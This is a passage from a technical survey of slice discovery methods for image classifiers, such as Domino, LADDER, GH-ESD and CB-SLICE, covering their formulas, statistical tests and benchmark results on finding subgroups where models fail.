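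Spotlight, an earlier method, searches for high error and relies on the network's features for coherence. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, give an example with penultimate-layer features $x_i$ the weight $k_i = \max(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\, 0)$, which is positive only within a ball around the centre $\mu$. The method moves and resizes the ball to solve

$$\max_{\mu,\, \tau}\; \frac{\sum_i k_i\, \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S,$$

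where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Without the minimum size $S$, the ball would shrink onto the single worst example.

On a set of Amazon reviews, this worked better than listing the reviews with the highest loss. Those were almost all mislabelled, while the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the English-trained sentiment model consistently classified as negative.

But d'Eon and colleagues warn that Spotlight may fail on a classifier that has learned a shortcut. If a network trained on Waterbirds represents mainly the background, its representation of a landbird on water will be close to those of many waterbirds on water. Any region around that landbird has a low average loss, because the network classifies most of the neighbours correctly.

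### How Domino works

Domino uses the true label and the prediction separately instead of combining them into a loss. It has three steps:

1. Embed every held-out image with CLIP, and reduce the embedding to 128 numbers.
2. Fit a mixture model that groups images with similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction.
3. Find the phrase whose text embedding best matches what is distinctive about each slice.

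The mixture model treats each slice as a source of examples with its own typical embeddings, labels and predictions. It chooses the parameters $\phi$ of all the slices to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $P(S_j)$ is the share of the data in slice $j$, $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's prediction. The embeddings in a slice follow a Gaussian distribution.

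The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose two slices fit an image's embedding and true label equally well, but the observed prediction has probability 0.9 under the first slice and 0.5 under the second. With $\gamma = 1$, the first slice is favoured by a factor of 1.8. With $\gamma = 10$, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues use, the factor is $1.8^{10}$, or about 357.

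The embedding contributes 128 numbers, so a slice that fitted each of them 4.7% better would match this factor of about 357, since $1.047^{128} \approx 357$. With $\gamma = 1$, an advantage of half a percent per number would outweigh the prediction, and the slices would depend almost entirely on what the images look like.

Raising $\gamma$ too far instead produces slices that share a type of error and little else. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, measured this trade-off on a version of Domino that omits the true labels. As they raised $\gamma$, the accuracy gap between the best and worst slices widened before the slices became less coherent. Coherence began to fall sharply when $\gamma$ exceeded about 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for skin lesions.

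Domino fits 25 slices and returns those whose predicted labels differ most from their true labels. It starts each slice from one cell of the *confusion matrix*, the table that sorts examples by true label and prediction. When slices started from ordinary clusters of embeddings instead, they mixed errors with correct predictions.

To name a slice, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the most common class in it. It then picks the phrase $t$ with the largest dot product:

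$$\underset{t}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\; z_t^{\top}\big(\bar z_{\text{slice}} - \bar z_{\text{class}}\big).$$

For a slice of waterbirds on land, the average embedding reflects both the bird and the forest behind it. The average for the whole waterbird class reflects the same kind of bird, mostly on water. Subtracting the class average from the slice average removes most of the bird's contribution and leaves the difference between forest and water. The result describes how the slice differs from its class, but that difference may not be why the classifier fails on it.

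The candidate phrases come from outside the dataset. For ImageNet photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of …". For CelebA, a language model filled in thirty portrait templates, such as "a photo of a … woman". Users don't have to guess which group is failing, but the vocabulary they supply must be able to describe it.

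### The test on 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on the 1,235 constructed settings of dcbench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues later used to test InfEmbed. Of these settings, 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use EEG recordings of brain activity. In each setting, a trained classifier does at least 10 points worse on a known slice. The naming results in the table are for photographs only and count synonyms as correct.

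| Type of slice | How the setting creates it | Settings | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | A subclass makes up 1% to 10% of its class | 202 | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | The label has a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another attribute | 706 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 1% to 30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong | 327 | 39.0% | 48.7% |

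The main score was precision at ten, the share of the top ten examples in the best-matching discovered slice that belonged to the true slice. Domino identified 36% of the true slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The real rate of useful discoveries could be higher, because a trained classifier may also do badly on slices that nobody planted, and the evaluation doesn't count those.

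The correct name ranked first among thousands of phrases in more than a third of cases, far better than chance. But a developer who read only the top phrase would still get the wrong name more than half the time.

Training on text seems to have mattered more for naming slices than for finding them. On photographs with trained classifiers, CLIP was no better for finding slices than BiT, the image-only network that Sohoni and colleagues had tried with GEORGE. CLIP did better, by 9 points, only when Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced the classifiers with simulated predictions so that the planted slice was the only systematic weakness.

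### Why the confusion matrix wins on shortcuts

In the correlation settings, which are the ones that involve shortcuts, a much simpler method that uses no embedding beat Domino's mixture model. It returns each cell of the confusion matrix as a slice. With two classes, this gives one slice of false positives, one of false negatives and two of correct predictions.

If a classifier relied entirely on a shortcut, such as the background rule for Waterbirds, these cells would be the true groups. Real classifiers rely on shortcuts only partly, but the minority groups can still make up most of their errors.

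Suppose both classes are equally common, the spurious attribute is present in half of the images, and its correlation with the label is 0.5. The minority group is then a quarter of its class. If the classifier gets 40% of that group and 10% of the rest of the class wrong, the group accounts for 57% of the class's errors (errors in the group make up $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.100$ of the class, and errors in the rest make up $0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.075$). With the same error rates, a rare subclass that makes up 5% of its class would account for 17% of the class's errors.

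The embedding therefore helps much more when the slice is rare. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model reached a precision of 0.64, about twice that of the next best method. On correlation slices, the embedding may even make results worse, because CLIP is likely to group portraits by pose, lighting or age, which may have nothing to do with the shortcut.

When Eyuboglu and colleagues used the classifier's own features in Domino, the features scored nearly 15 points below CLIP over all the photograph settings, but the gap was much smaller on correlation slices. The researchers point out that a classifier that relies on an attribute has to represent it. This is compatible with the warning about Spotlight, because although the features represent the background, a method also needs the labels and predictions to separate the landbirds on water from the waterbirds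 around them.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) clustered the own features of X-ray classifiers for pneumothorax and recovered the chest-drain shortcut. The classifiers performed differently on men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the test set had the same share of drains in both sexes.

For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the clusters suggested a previously unknown shortcut. Among patients without the condition, ECG cables were visible in 95% of the images the researchers checked from the worst slice and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, cables were visible in 50% of the images from the worst slice and 99% of those from the best. Cables seem to make the classifier more likely to diagnose atelectasis. The method did not name the slices, so the researchers had to notice the cables themselves and then label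 100 images from each slice.

A confusion matrix can't separate several minority groups in the same class, because their errors fall into the same cells. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) tested this harder case on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. Each of six classes appeared mostly in one of six contexts, which left five minority groups per class. Domino's precision among the top ten examples was 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA, but only 0.24 to 0.27 on NICO++.

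FACTS, the paper's own method, scored 0.56 to 0.62. It first trains a network with a heavy penalty on large parameters, which makes the network rely more on the shortcut. It then fits a separate mixture model for each class, using CLIP embeddings and the biased network's raw scores for every class. On the version of NICO++ with the strongest correlation, CLIP alone gave a precision of 0.38, and adding the predicted label did not change it. The biased network's scores gave 0.58 alone and 0.62 with CLIP, so most of the useful information for finding shortcut slices came from the biased network.

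### More recent tests

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, reran the comparison on the 886 settings that are publicly available. Their method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space and looks for a set of images with high losses and many links between them. It gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

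$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,\,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n,$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of images and $\alpha$ is the largest share of them that the slice may contain. The table gives precision among the top ten. PlaneSpot clusters a two-dimensional map of the classifier's own features.

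| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Correlation slices were the hardest type for both Domino and MCSD. Yu and colleagues did not include the confusion-matrix baseline, so it is unclear whether MCSD does better than that baseline on shortcuts. On ordinary CelebA, all the images they sampled from MCSD's slice of misclassified blond people showed men, compared with just over half of those from Domino's slice. However, MCSD does not name the slices it finds.

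In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) obtained much lower scores for Domino on Waterbirds, including a precision among the top ten of 0.53 rather than 1.0. One likely reason is that they drew a new validation set for discovery from the skewed training data, as a developer who didn't know about the shortcut would, whereas the official validation set is balanced between backgrounds.

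They also measured the whole slice and found that only 5% of the images in Domino's matched slices belonged to the true group. That is no more than the group's share of its class, so beyond the first few examples Domino had not isolated the group. The top-ten and whole-slice scores were closer on CelebA (0.61 and 0.49) and on MetaShift, a set of images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors (0.75 and 0.58). Spotlight scored 0.05 on Waterbirds by both measures, as d'Eon and colleagues had feared.

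CB-SLICE scored about 0.8 for the top ten on Waterbirds and 0.7 or more for the whole slice. It analyses a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that first predicts human-labelled concepts and then predicts the class from them. CB-SLICE clusters the errors by which concepts the model got wrong. But on Waterbirds the labelled concepts include the background, so CB-SLICE is given labels for the attribute that the other methods have to discover. It is a good way to find which of many labelled attributes causes a failure, but the scores don't show that it can find an unlabelled one.

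### What the embedding leaves out

Domino can find only slices that its embedding separates, and it can name only those that the embedding connects with the right words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) confirms that CLIP matches images and captions as unordered collections of concepts. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it can't reliably tell the correct caption from one with the colours swapped. According to the paper's title, this problem doesn't arise when images are compared with images or text with text. Clustering CLIP's image embeddings may therefore separate two groups that CLIP still matches to the same name.

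Names can also be misleading when the slice is coherent. Konforti and colleagues applied Domino's naming step to a slice of women whom a CelebA classifier had mistaken for men, and one explanation was "man". That may describe how CLIP represents these images relative to the average woman, but a developer can't tell from it what to fix.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the order of the steps. Domino searches for slices without requiring them to match any concept, and describes them only afterwards. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) also found in a user study that a description shared by the images in a slice does not prove that the classifier fails on everything that fits it.

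CLIP learned mostly from ordinary pictures, so Eyuboglu and colleagues expected it to represent X-rays poorly. They trained new cross-modal embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and did the same for EEG recordings. In simulated settings, this raised precision from 0.70 with BiT to 0.77 on X-rays, and from 0.53 with an image-free seizure classifier's features to 0.70 on EEG. Domino used fragments of doctors' reports as candidate names. When a seizure detector did badly on young patients, Domino returned reports that mentioned a young age.

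Specialised training may matter less for detecting that a classifier fails on some group. Bissoto and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary CLIP and BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text, exposed similar accuracy gaps on chest X-rays. The true slices in those X-rays are unknown, and the study didn't try to name slices with text, so it provides no evidence that ordinary CLIP can describe a medical failure.

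In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) used written reports and recorded metadata as well as images. They planted three flaws in chest X-ray classifiers and ran Domino's mixture model on different combinations of BiomedCLIP embeddings. The scores are again precision among the top ten, except in the last row, which gives the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute.

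| Input | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| All errors, without slicing | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Slicing by image more than doubled precision on the rare slice but added only about 10 points on the correlation slice, where the plain list of errors was already fairly good. The comparison is also tilted towards slicing, because its score comes from the best of up to five slices, chosen using the true answer. Metadata did so well on the rare slice because it records the planted attribute, a lateral view, so an ordinary breakdown by view would also have revealed the problem.

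Liu, Bhatia and Fetit explain a slice by listing the words that appear more often in the reports or metadata of its misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. For the correlation slice, where the shortcut was medical devices, these words included "tube" and "line". This method doesn't rely on CLIP to connect pictures with words, but it works only if a radiologist mentioned the relevant feature.

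Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in X-rays, using real data with no planted flaw. They divided the X-rays into 15 subgroups using a simplified Domino with ordinary image-text embeddings. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these subgroups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by metadata such as age, sex and race.

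The range is wider partly because the method clusters by the classifier's predictions. In the subgroup with 61% accuracy, the classifier called almost every image positive, whether or not the heart was enlarged, so the subgroup is more a collection of positive predictions than a newly discovered kind of patient.

The researchers described the subgroups by comparing them with the more than 80 attributes recorded in a dataset. Seven of the 15 descriptions still include the word "unknown". Two subgroups are both described as "support devices, unknown", but the classifier detects 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other.

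## Can failing groups be proposed in words first and then tested?

Domino forms a group of images first and names it afterwards, so the name may not explain the failure. Several newer methods instead start from a list of attributes in words, such as "forest background" or "chest tube", mark which images have each attribute, and check whether the classifier makes more errors on those images. Any failing group they find already has a description.

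### The test

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit call an attribute $a$ an *error attribute* of class $y$ if

$$e(S_{y,a}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg a}),$$

where $S_{y,a}$ is the set of examples in the class that have the attribute, $S_{y,\neg a}$ is the rest of the class, and $e$ is the error rate. The comparison stays within one class because an attribute could otherwise look harmful just by being common in the harder class.

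The symbol $\gg$ does not specify how large the gap must be. One standard way to decide is a two-proportion z-test:

$$z = \frac{e_a - e_{\neg a}}{\sqrt{e(1-e)\left(\frac{1}{n_a} + \frac{1}{n_{\neg a}}\right)}}.$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_{\neg a}$ are the two error rates, $n_a$ and $n_{\neg a}$ are the sizes of the two sets, and $e$ is the error rate of the whole class.

Suppose a validation set has 2,000 waterbirds, 200 of them in front of a forest. The classifier misclassifies 40 of those 200 (20%) and 160 of the other 1,800 (8.9%). The denominator of $z$ is 0.022, so $z$ is about 5.0. If the forest made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in three million tests.

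Suppose the classifier also misclassifies 17 of the 100 birds under a cloudy sky and 183 of the other 1,900. This gives $z = 2.4$ and a p-value of about 0.008, which would be convincing for a single test. But a developer who tests 100 irrelevant attributes should expect about five to have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold, and about one to have a p-value as low as the cloudy sky's.

The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05/100 = 0.0005, so the forest passes and the cloudy sky fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

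$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}.$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted attributes to 5%. Its thresholds for the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015 and 0.002. If those p-values are 0.0000003, 0.0008, 0.0012 and 0.008, and the rest are above 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first three attributes and Bonferroni accepts only the first.

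The number of tests grows quickly when a method considers combinations of attributes. Forty yes-or-no attributes define 80 single-attribute groups and 3,120 two-attribute groups. The test also needs images that were not used to suggest the attributes, because a group selected for its high error rate tends to look worse than it is.

### LADDER: hypotheses from captions and reports

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use a language model to propose the attributes. Their method has six steps:

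1. Learn a linear map $\pi$ that turns the classifier's features $\phi(x)$ into approximate CLIP embeddings.
2. Within a class, take the average mapped features of the correctly classified images and subtract the average for the misclassified ones.
3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences whose text embeddings best match this difference. The sentences come from automatic captions for photographs and from radiology text for medical images.
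4. Give the sentences to GPT-4o, which proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes five test sentences for each.
5. Score every image by the similarity between $\pi(\phi(x))$ and the average embedding of the test sentences, and treat images with low scores as lacking the attribute.
6. Report those images as a failing slice if their error rate exceeds that of the class by at least 10%.

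LADDER therefore looks for attributes whose *absence* is associated with errors. For waterbirds, the retrieved sentences mentioned oceans and boats, and GPT-4o proposed bodies of water as an attribute. Ghosh and colleagues kept words such as "water" and "background" out of the prompt, so the attribute had to come from the captions.

The 10% margin is not a significance test, so a small set of images can pass it by chance. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of a class and the margin means ten percentage points, a random set of 20 images from that class has a 13% chance of passing, while a random set of 200 would almost never pass.

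Step 5 has a further problem because it uses the classifier's own features to judge whether an image has the attribute. If a classifier misses a collapsed lung, its features for that X-ray may be far from "chest tube" whether or not a tube is visible. In the published results, accuracy was about 98% on X-rays of collapsed lungs that LADDER marked as having chest tubes and 31% on those it marked as having none. When Ghosh and colleagues used separate tube annotations to score a standard classifier, its accuracy on patients without tubes was 60.3%. Differences between the sets of images may explain part of the discrepancy between 31% and 60.3%, but LADDER's marks probably exaggerate the gap in accuracy between X-rays with and without tubes.

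To correct the classifier, LADDER turns the similarity scores into yes-or-no *pseudo-labels*. For each attribute, it refits the last layer on held-out images balanced by those labels. It then classifies each new image with the version of the last layer whose attribute the image matches best. The table gives worst-group accuracies. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) also refits the last layer on held-out data, but balances the data by the true groups.

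| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| NIH chest X-rays | 60.3% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| RSNA mammograms | 69.8% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| VinDr mammograms | 45.6% | 67.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

The comparison with DFR suggests that access to held-out data does not explain the whole gain. Using better captions from GPT-4o instead of those from BLIP, an older captioning model, raised worst-group accuracy slightly further, to 93.1% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA.

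Language can also express relations that a list of tags would miss. Ghosh and colleagues pasted a yellow box and a red box onto bird photographs. The yellow box was on the left in 95% of the training images of one class. Given captions that described the boxes, the language model proposed "relative positioning of red and yellow box" as the cause of the errors. Testing such a proposal is harder, since CLIP often fails to match words to the right objects in a picture.

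### GH-ESD: testing for a trend

Object detectors and segmentation models can fail on one object in an image and succeed on the rest. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests hypotheses on individual objects and regions. Some hypotheses come from a language model given only a description of the task, and others come from captions of regions in the dataset. Hypotheses include "bicycle partially occluded by a person" and dumpsters that look like trucks.

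A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then answers whether each region fits each hypothesis. GH-ESD uses the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" to compute a matching score between 0 and 1:

$$c_h(u) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}},$$

where $u$ is the region and $h$ the hypothesis. If "yes" scores two points higher than "no", the result is 0.88.

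GH-ESD tests whether errors become more common as regions match the hypothesis better, rather than comparing two error rates. It keeps the regions with matching scores above 0.5, sorts them by score, divides them into overlapping windows, and fits a line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than two percentage points for each 0.1 rise in the matching score.

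This rule rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. But a window can contain as few as five regions, and the steepest of many noisy slopes can easily be large by chance. A variant uses Spearman's rank correlation, and requires a correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. It did about as well as the slope rule, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.78 against 0.77, and its results were stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The variant seems the safer choice because it accounts for chance.

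To evaluate GH-ESD, Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark from over 12,000 photographs. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, and described 42 failing groups in words. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking the members of each group. On the 21 detection groups, GH-ESD's precision among the top ten was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. On the 21 segmentation groups, GH-ESD averaged 0.81, although it scored zero on one group, surfboards on land.

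GH-ESD also returned a much shorter list than HiBug2, with 102 accepted hypotheses compared to 3,666 combinations. Of GH-ESD's hypotheses, 74% matched a true group in meaning, and together they covered 90% of the groups. For HiBug2, 36% of the combinations matched, and they covered 71% of the groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches and had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses.

The benchmark favours methods that describe groups in words, because it includes only groups that people managed to describe, and the researchers replaced all predictions outside those groups with correct answers. In ordinary use, a detector also makes errors that fit no description.

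GH-ESD's precision among the top ten was 1.00 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 0.64 to 0.69 on NICO++, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for FACTS on NICO++. However, the language model's prompt for Waterbirds described the birds as pasted onto different backgrounds, and its prompt for NICO++ listed all six contexts. These scores show that GH-ESD can test a suspected shortcut, but they are weak evidence that it can propose one without such hints.

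The discovered groups may also help repair a detector. Group DRO with the occluded-bicycle hypothesis raised average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 28.6. However, Group DRO used a learning rate five times higher, so the hypothesis may not account for all of the extra gain.

### When the marks are wrong

If the annotating model marks the wrong images, the test compares the wrong groups. In GH-ESD, the choice of annotating model affected precision much more than the choice of model that proposed the hypotheses. Precision on NICO++ was 0.69 when Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the hypotheses, and 0.68 and 0.67 when two other language models did. Replacing the annotating vision-language model with SigLIP, an embedding model similar to CLIP, lowered precision to 0.51.

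*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* measures these errors directly. CLIP labelled pedestrians in street and railway scenes, and people checked 60 images per attribute. The table lists estimated precision, then recall.

| Attribute | BDD100K (streets) | Cityscapes (streets) | RailSem19 (railways) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.87 |
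| Young | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.56 / 0.97 | 0.42 / 0.94 |
| Dark skin | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.76 |
| Bright clothing | 0.81 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.23 | 0.79 / 0.66 |

In the railway scenes, fewer than half of the pedestrians CLIP labelled "young" were young. In Cityscapes, CLIP missed the bright clothing on about three quarters of the pedestrians who wore it. CLIP made these errors even though the researchers had first removed the smallest pedestrians, who are the hardest to label.

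Random labelling errors make a real gap look smaller, because they mix the two groups. If the error rates of the annotating model are known, a developer can undo the mixing. Let $u$ be the share of marked images that really have the attribute and $v$ the share of unmarked images that really lack it. With observed error rates $e_1$ for marked images and $e_0$ for unmarked ones, the estimated error rate for images that really have the attribute is

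$$\hat e = \frac{v\,e_1 - (1-u)\,e_0}{u + v - 1}.$$

In the forest example, $e_1$ was 20% and $e_0$ was 8.9%. If half of the marked images show a forest ($u = 0.5$) and 98% of the unmarked ones do not ($v = 0.98$), the corrected error rate is about 32%. When $u + v$ is close to 1, the marks carry almost no information and the formula becomes unstable, so the method discards such groups.

The formula assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on images that the annotating model labels correctly and incorrectly. That assumption can fail when, for example, a blurred image causes both models to make errors. LADDER is especially likely to violate it because its marks come from the classifier's own features.

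The same paper tested the correction on a public classifier that should classify CelebA portraits as "person". The classifier got 5.6% of them wrong, often answering "artifact" for people in hats. CelebA's attribute labels provide the true error rates.

| Group | Observed error rate | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
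| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

CLIP marked 7,393 portraits as women in hats, but CelebA has only 2,947, so at least 60% of the marks were wrong. Across the paper's seven top-ranked groups, the observed rate was too low every time, by 16 points on average. The corrected rate was off by about 10 points on average and was usually too high. The correction is good enough to show that the classifier has a serious problem with hats, but less reliable for ranking the groups.

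### Starting from concepts or reports

Konforti and colleagues' CB-SLICE needs no separate annotating model, because it analyses a concept bottleneck model, which already predicts labelled concepts. It clusters examples, but in a space where each axis has a name.

For every misclassified image, CB-SLICE first measures how much each concept influences the predicted class:

$$T_i = (1 - \hat c_i)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{c_i = 0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{c_i = 1} \,\|\, \hat y).$$

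Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$, $\hat y$ is the predicted class distribution, and $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are the distributions after setting the concept to absent or present. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the prediction moves. CB-SLICE keeps the most influential concepts for each class, clusters the misclassified images by their scores on those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it. $T_i$ is small when the model is nearly certain about a concept, even if the model is wrong about that concept, which is one weakness of the method.

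Because the concepts have true labels, CB-SLICE can identify clusters where the model fails because it predicts a concept wrongly. The model failed on one group of landbirds on water because it took them for medium-sized birds, 94% of which are waterbirds in this dataset. In an artificial task of adding two handwritten digits, the model systematically read some threes as twos.

In other clusters, the model predicts every listed concept correctly, but the concepts rarely appear together in the training data. In a task that involved telling men from women in CelebA, one such cluster contained blond men without big noses. About 1.5% of men had blond hair and no big nose, compared with 22% of women. Clusters like this call for more examples of the rare combination, whereas a misread concept calls for clearer or more varied examples of that concept.

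CB-SLICE analyzes only errors, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds on images with the same concepts. For instance, the model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water. A developer would still need to compare error rates before concluding that a description identifies a failing group.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit also cluster first, and the words they then extract from reports and metadata can serve as candidate attributes. They rank these words with a score that favours those that are rare in other texts. A second score measures whether a word's embedding is closer to the failing images than to correctly classified ones. Neither score gives the two error rates in the definition of an error attribute, so the words are still hypotheses.

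In one test, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit corrupted the labels of frontal chest X-rays. The top word was "portable" with slicing and "normal" without it. Portable machines usually take frontal images, so "portable" was a correct clue, but seeing why requires some knowledge of radiology.

### Groups outside the vocabulary

A developer can use a readable hypothesis to decide which new images to collect, and anyone can test it again on other data. But a method cannot propose an attribute that is missing from its vocabulary. The CelebA search found hats because "wearing hat" was on its list. LADDER's sentences for mammograms came from templates covering about ten kinds of finding, including calcifications, which were the shortcut in those datasets.

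Open-ended proposals reduce this problem but do not remove it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their generated hypotheses may be incomplete. Precision was 0.62 with hypotheses based on general knowledge alone, 0.21 with those based on the dataset alone, and 0.73 with both, so each source supplied groups that the other missed. LADDER also worked less well on chest X-rays with machine-written reports than with real ones. All these methods could miss a shortcut that nobody would write down, such as a faint processing artefact.

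### Asking a person for a few labels

A person can also define a group by examples, without needing a phrase that a model can interpret. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, train a small classifier to recognise members of a slice and ask a person to label only the examples that would improve it most. One selection method, *least confidence*, picks the example whose most probable answer has the lowest probability. They retrain the classifier after each round of labelling.

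They tested this on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using internal features of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The slices were groups already defined in the data, including comments about women or Christians and comments marked with reactions such as "disagree" or "sad". For the "disagree" slice, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504 (2%), while a simpler linear classifier reached 81.0% with 3,500 labels. The linear classifier did better on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, few of them active at once. With those features, it reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels.

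Choosing uncertain examples worked better than choosing varied or random ones. A few hundred labels were enough for the identity slices, which have recognisable vocabulary, but some reaction slices barely improved with fewer than 1,000.

The 85.8% is hard to interpret because Zhang, Wald and colleagues do not report what share of the comments belongs to the slice. If it were 20%, always answering "no" would score 80%. The figure is also the best test result from several configurations, so a new slice might need more labels. The experiments measure only how well the classifier recognises members of a slice. Somebody must first suspect the group, and then check that the language model makes more errors on it.

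## How often do slice discovery methods find the true failing groups?

A slice discovery method usually returns a list of suspected groups. Precision among the top ten, the score used for Domino's 36%, measures how well the best entry on the list matches a failing group the researchers already know about. It doesn't measure how many failing groups the list misses or how many of its entries are false alarms.

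### Why false alarms are hard to count

To count misses or false alarms, a researcher needs a complete list of the groups the classifier fails on, and nobody has such a list for real data. Planting a failure in a photograph classifier gives one known group, but the classifier probably has other weaknesses. If a method then returns a slice that nobody planted, such as dogs in snow, that slice could be a false alarm or a real discovery.

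Recorded attributes may not show whether a method has found the true failing groups, because they can miss the pattern behind a failure, as Yu and colleagues point out. Nobody can check every possible group either. With only 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group can require, exclude or ignore, there are $3^{20}$ possible groups, or about 3.5 billion. *HiBug2* (2025) even states that failing slices have no ground truth.

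Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoid the problem by generating artificial images and training networks to fail on chosen groups, which they call blindspots. This lets them count both misses and false alarms.

Let $G_1, \dots, G_M$ be the true failing groups and $S_1, \dots, S_K$ the slices that a method returns. A slice *belongs* to a group if enough of its images come from that group:

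$$\frac{|S_k \cap G_m|}{|S_k|} \ge \lambda_p.$$

The method *covers* a group if all the slices that belong to it, taken together, contain at least a share $\lambda_r$ of its images. The two rates are then

$$\text{discovery rate} = \frac{\text{number of true groups covered}}{M},$$

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{number of slices that belong to no true group}}{K}.$$

Pooling the slices gives a method credit for finding "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" separately when the classifier fails on all zebras.

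Suppose a classifier fails on group A, with 100 images, and group B, with 50. A method returns three slices that don't overlap. The first has 60 images, 54 of them from A. The second has 40 images, 34 of them from A. The third has 50 images, 25 of them from B. With both thresholds at 0.8, the first two slices belong to A and together contain 88% of it, so the method covers A but not B. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3. With both thresholds at 0.5, the same slices give a discovery rate of 1 and a false discovery rate of 0.

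### SpotCheck

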